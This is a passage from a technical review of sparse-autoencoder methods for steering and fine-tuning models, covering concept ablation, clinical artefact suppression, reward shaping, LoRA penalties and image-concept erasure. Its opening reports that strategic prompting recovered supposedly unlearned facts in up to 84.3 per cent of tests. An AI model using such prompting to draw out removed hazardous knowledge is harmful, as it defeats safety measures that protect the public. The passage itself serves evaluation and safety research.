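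These figures show that a low test score is poor evidence that a model has lost knowledge. They don't measure how dangerous the models remain, because recognising the right answer among four is easier than explaining how to carry out an attack. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study with a similar result. On standard tests, the models seemed to have forgotten information, but they seemed to have forgotten less when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests.

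The same doubt applies to SAE clamping, which Muhamed and colleagues also tested with multiple-choice questions. Their result shows that clamping can block correct answers on such a test while the clamp is active, but not that the knowledge is gone, because clamping doesn't change the weights that store it.

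## Can decoder directions be used within fine-tuning?

A developer who wants a lasting change has to put it into the weights, but can still use an SAE to influence what training changes. Adila and colleagues' joint adaptation trained weights and activations together without an SAE. Four other approaches use SAE features during training to remove a concept while the model learns, protect unrelated features, produce training targets, or supply the directions along which a trained module steers. All four need gradients, which plain steering avoids. They differ in how easily a developer can undo and explain the change.

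### Removing a concept while the model learns

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended, as emergent misalignment shows. Suppose a developer trains a model to write formally when asked, but every training example is about a wedding. The model can reach an equally low loss by linking formal writing to weddings instead of to the request.

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which reimplemented the method for comparison, describes how it works:

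1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change.
2. Analyse the changes with an SAE or principal component analysis, and pick the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune again, removing those directions at the chosen layers.
4. Stop removing them once training is over.

Step 3 is projection removal for several directions at once:

$$x' = x - QQ^\top x$$

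The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions.

A small example shows why the developer can stop removing the concept after training. Suppose a model's formality is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a$ is 1 if the user asks for formal writing and $b$ is 1 if the text is about a wedding; otherwise each is 0. In every training example both are 1, and the desired output is 1. Gradient descent from zero raises the two weights equally and stops at 0.5 each, so text about a wedding gets a formality of 0.5 even when the user hasn't asked for formal writing. If the developer sets $b$ to 0 during training, $w_2$ gets no gradient and stays at 0, while $w_1$ rises to 1. Weddings then have no effect on formality, even when $b$ is restored after training. In a real network, the projection may miss part of the concept, and the model could learn from what remains.

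Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reports that models trained on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code themselves. Ablating four SAE features during generation left the rate of insecure code at 88 per cent, but ablating them during fine-tuning reduced it to 0. This is weak evidence, because Enkhbayar gives few details of either experiment. Amplifying the same features had no significant effect, which makes it hard to explain why ablating them during training should matter so much.

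### Removing artefacts from medical predictions

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tested a similar idea more thoroughly. They trained classifiers to predict from intensive-care patients' discharge notes which patients would die within 30 days. A classifier can learn to rely on a note's template or punctuation, which may correlate with deaths in one set of records without reflecting the patient's health.

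They used two medical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, and trained SAEs with 8,192 features on their activations. A general-purpose language model then labelled each feature three times. Mu and Chen suppressed a feature only if all three labels described it as an artefact of formatting or anonymisation with no relation to mortality. They froze the layers up to the SAE and trained the later layers on the edited activations:

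$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $A$ is the set of artefact features. This ablates many features at once and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (left of each arrow) with fine-tuning under suppression (right), using TopK SAEs. AUROC is the probability that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The last column shows results on 42,548 notes from an older database that the classifiers had not trained on.

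| Model and layer | F1, fixed threshold | F1, tuned threshold | AUROC | AUROC, older notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.255 → 0.284 | 0.261 → 0.270 | 0.825 → 0.843 | 0.803 → 0.828 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.260 → 0.296 | 0.294 → 0.300 | 0.832 → 0.858 | 0.826 → 0.842 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.203 → 0.304 | 0.279 → 0.309 | 0.856 → 0.852 | 0.850 → 0.843 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.176 → 0.279 | 0.329 → 0.341 | 0.867 → 0.874 | 0.848 → 0.853 |

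Suppression slightly improved the ranking of patients in three of the four settings, and these gains in AUROC were statistically significant on the main test. The gains in F1 were larger, but they shrank when the threshold for predicting death was tuned on separate data, and none of the remaining differences was significant.

The older notes provide little evidence of robustness. They come from the same hospital, and the SAEs were trained partly on notes from the same database. Mu and Chen say that the older notes do not test distribution shift. Every result also comes from a single training run.

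The predictions got worse when Mu and Chen instead suppressed an equal number of features related to mortality, so the choice of features did matter. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training requires no SAE at run time. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, this gave an AUROC of 0.855, close to the 0.858 from suppression, but it did worse than suppression in the other three settings.

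This method is harder to undo than plain steering. CAFT stops the ablation after training, but Mu and Chen's classifier needs it permanently, because the later layers have only ever trained on edited activations. In return, the developer gets a list of the suppressed features and can estimate how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction:

$$A_i = \sum_t f_i(x_t)\,d_i^\top \nabla_{x'_t} s$$

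The score $s$ is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. On 30 notes, these estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.976 with the actual effect of removing each feature. Features for palliative care raised the predicted risk, and features for walking independently lowered it.

### Changing the reward instead of the activations

A developer can also use a feature to change the training objective. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference training, which rewards a model for producing the kind of answer that people or other models preferred. They subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

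$$r'(p, y) = r(p, y) - \lambda\,s_u(p, y)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $s_u$ could be the activation of an SAE feature. The SAE only detects a concept, so the decoder direction is not used.

Preference training had made Llama 3.1 8B overuse bold type, emojis, tables and similar formatting. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, but most methods reduced the other kinds too. Using SAE features to adjust the reward or filter the training data reduced the other kinds less, but it also reduced the targeted kind less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains both results, since a single feature may cover only bold type in one kind of document.

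They also found that when they used a steering vector to strengthen refusals while training on the preferred answers, the vector had less effect on the finished model. They suggest that training rewards the model for finding a way around the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.

### Protecting unrelated features

Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, use an SAE to limit what a model forgets during LoRA training. They add two penalties to the ordinary loss:

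$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_c\,\lVert (I - UU^\top)BA \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_a\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_R(x_{\text{new}}) - f_R(x_{\text{old}}) \rVert_2^2$$

The confinement penalty, weighted by $\lambda_c$, discourages LoRA from writing outside the span of the task features' decoder directions. The task features are those with the largest estimated effect on the training loss, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span their directions. The anchor penalty, weighted by $\lambda_a$, discourages fine-tuning from moving other features away from their values in the original model. It applies to a set $R$ of the 128 such features that are most active on the training examples.

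The wedding example shows why confinement is not enough. If $d_1 = (1, 0)$ is the only task direction, LoRA can add $(2, 0)$ to an activation without any confinement penalty. But if the SAE detects parties with the encoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, this addition raises an already active party feature by 1.2, and the anchor penalty counts that change.

Kowsar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions and tested whether it could still answer trivia questions. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 61.5 to 27.6 per cent with LoRA alone, but only to 43.5 per cent with the penalties. An AI judge rated its responses to instructions 6.2 out of 10 with the penalties and 5.8 without. On two other sets of questions, LoRA alone did not lower accuracy, and the penalties made little difference.

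The method also worked for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across ten training tasks, average accuracy on four unrelated image sets fell from 82.6 to 74.1 per cent with LoRA and to 80.2 per cent with the penalties. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes lower with the penalties. For reading house numbers, it was 85.8 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent with LoRA.

After CLIP was fine-tuned on aircraft pictures, its accuracy on one unrelated dataset was 53.1 per cent with LoRA alone, about 66 per cent with either penalty added, and 72.0 per cent with both. Forcing LoRA to write only along the task directions gave 43.8 per cent, which was worse than LoRA alone.

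The anchor penalty may not need carefully chosen features. In Llama, anchoring 128 random features gave an average of 22.1 per cent on the three sets of questions, compared with 22.6 per cent for the chosen features and 17.1 per cent for LoRA alone.

The finished model does not need the SAE, and a developer can remove the LoRA as easily as any other. The developer knows which features the penalties favoured or protected and can measure how far each one moved. This gives only a partial account of what changed, because the LoRA can still write in directions that no label describes.

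### Writing the effect of steering into the weights

Blank and colleagues' experiment, which fine-tuned an unsteered model on a steered model's text, showed that training can pass on the effect of a decoder direction. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, do this deliberately in image generators, using edited activations as targets instead of finished output. The method has four steps:

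1. Run the generator on 50 prompts with the concept and on others without it. Compare the SAE features in four blocks of the network, and choose the block whose best feature separates the two sets most clearly.
2. Record that block's inputs and outputs.
3. For prompts with the concept, multiply the relevant features by negative numbers and decode the result to get a new target output.
4. Train only that block to produce the new targets for prompts with the concept and its original outputs for the others.

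If $z_j$ is a feature's value and $s_j$ its score for relevance to the concept, the edited value is

$$\tilde z_j = a\,\frac{s_j}{s_{\max}}\,z_j$$

for features with at least a fifth of the highest score. The factor $a$ was −8 for nudity, so a top feature with a value of 2 became −16. The block, with weights $\theta$, then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underset{\text{concept}}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert g_\theta(h) - h - W_{\text{dec}}\tilde z - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\underset{\text{other}}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert g_\theta(h) - g_{\text{old}}(h) \rVert^2$$

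where $h$ is the block's input, and $g_\theta$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the new and original blocks. The SAE represents what the block adds to its input, which is why $h$ appears in the target. Xiahou and colleagues do not add the reconstruction error back, so the block also learns to reproduce that error on prompts with the concept.

They compared the method with SAeUron, which steers with an SAE at run time, and with ESD, a fine-tuning method. The table gives averages for nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. "Removed" is the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the concept. FID measures how much images of other things differ from the original model's, so lower is better. FID values are comparable only within a row.

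| Generator | Removed, SAeUron | Removed, ESD | Removed, new method | FID, SAeUron | FID, ESD | FID, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 43.7 | 17.2 | 80.0 | 27.9 | 0.6 | 29.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 22.9 | 28.2 | 69.1 | 27.8 | 37.5 | 30.5 |
| SDXL | 42.1 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 47.4 | 81.0 | 43.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.4 | 73.3 | 95.4 | 266.8 | 87.0 | 82.3 |

The new method was the only one of the three that removed most of the concepts in all four settings. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron removed slightly more but changed unrelated images drastically. SAeUron was built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for objects and styles, so having to adapt it may partly explain its poor results elsewhere. The two methods also choose and scale features differently. To find out whether training itself helps, Xiahou and colleagues would have to apply their own edit at run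 time and compare the results.

Some failures resemble those of plain steering. Removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person, and removing a parachute often left pieces of fabric. Parachutes involved more features than nudity did, and the method removed parachutes from only 45.6 per cent of one-step images. *PEAK* (2026), another erasure method guided by SAE features, found usable features for the character Mario even though the SAE's training prompts had not included him.

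The finished generator needs no SAE and runs at its original speed, whereas SAeUron made SDXL-Turbo 73 per cent slower. Training took about 11 minutes, excluding the time to load data. To undo the change, the developer has to restore the old block, and adjusting the strength of the change requires new targets and more training. If two concepts belong to different blocks, the developer can install both trained blocks or restore either one. Churches and parachutes shared a block, and training it to remove parachutes as well lowered the removal rate for churches from 80 to 64 per cent.

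The developer still knows which features produced the targets, but training can also change the block in ways those features do not describe. Further fine-tuning by users can bring back an erased concept, but Xiahou and colleagues excluded this from the threats they considered.

### Training the strength of each feature

Instead of choosing features and strengths by hand, a developer can leave the model and the SAE frozen and let gradient descent choose them. The simplest version learns one multiplier $m_i$ for each feature:

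$$x' = x + \sum_i (m_i - 1)\,f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = f_i(x)\,d_i^\top \nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}$$

A multiplier's gradient is zero whenever its feature is inactive, so multipliers for rare features get few updates. Multipliers also can't introduce a feature that is absent from the text.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a more flexible module that reads the activation and sets a separate strength for every feature on every token:

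$$v_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \tau_i,\ 0), \qquad u = W_a x + b_a, \qquad x' = x + \sum_i v_i\,d_i$$

With a threshold $\tau_i$ of 1, $u_i = 3$ adds two units of the feature, −3 subtracts two, and 0.5 does nothing. An L1 penalty on $v$ keeps most strengths at zero. Ferrao and colleagues trained this module at one layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using preferred and rejected answers, and compared it with full fine-tuning on the same objective.

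| Model | Training | Preference loss | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 6.99 | 30.1 | 53.5 |
| 2B | Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.3 | 4.4 |
| 2B | Feature strengths | 2.58 | 42.0 | 7.1 |
| 9B | None | 6.09 | 33.9 | 75.7 |
| 9B | Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.2 | 77.8 |
| 9B | Feature strengths | 2.46 | 43.7 | 0.0 |

Training the strengths lowered the preference loss about as much as full fine-tuning did, and in the 9B model slightly more. But the steered models wrote badly. When an AI judge compared the 9B model's answers with a reference model's, its win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent. The objective has no explicit penalty for moving far from the original model, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the module pushed some features to extreme values. The 2B model lost most of its mathematical ability under both steering and full fine-tuning,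 so steering alone can't explain the decline.

The main benefit was a clearer view of what the training had rewarded. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to sort the features by their labels, then switched off the module's changes to one group at a time. In the 2B model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the changes to style and formatting features, but only to 2.63 without the changes to features for subjects such as honesty and safety. The module had apparently learned to fit the preference data mostly by changing style and formatting.

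They then retrained the module without access to the style features. The 9B model's win rate recovered to 5.6 per cent and its mathematics score to 18.6 per cent, both far below the original model's. The labels also limit how much such an account can explain, because some of the features that the module amplified most in the 9B model were labelled as French instructions, medical statistics and software licences, which have no obvious connection to better answers.

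This approach keeps most of the reversibility of plain steering, because the developer can remove the module or scale its output without changing the model's weights. However, the module and the decoder must run whenever the change is active. For an SAE with 65,536 features and activations of 2,304 numbers, $W_a$ alone adds about 151 million parameters.
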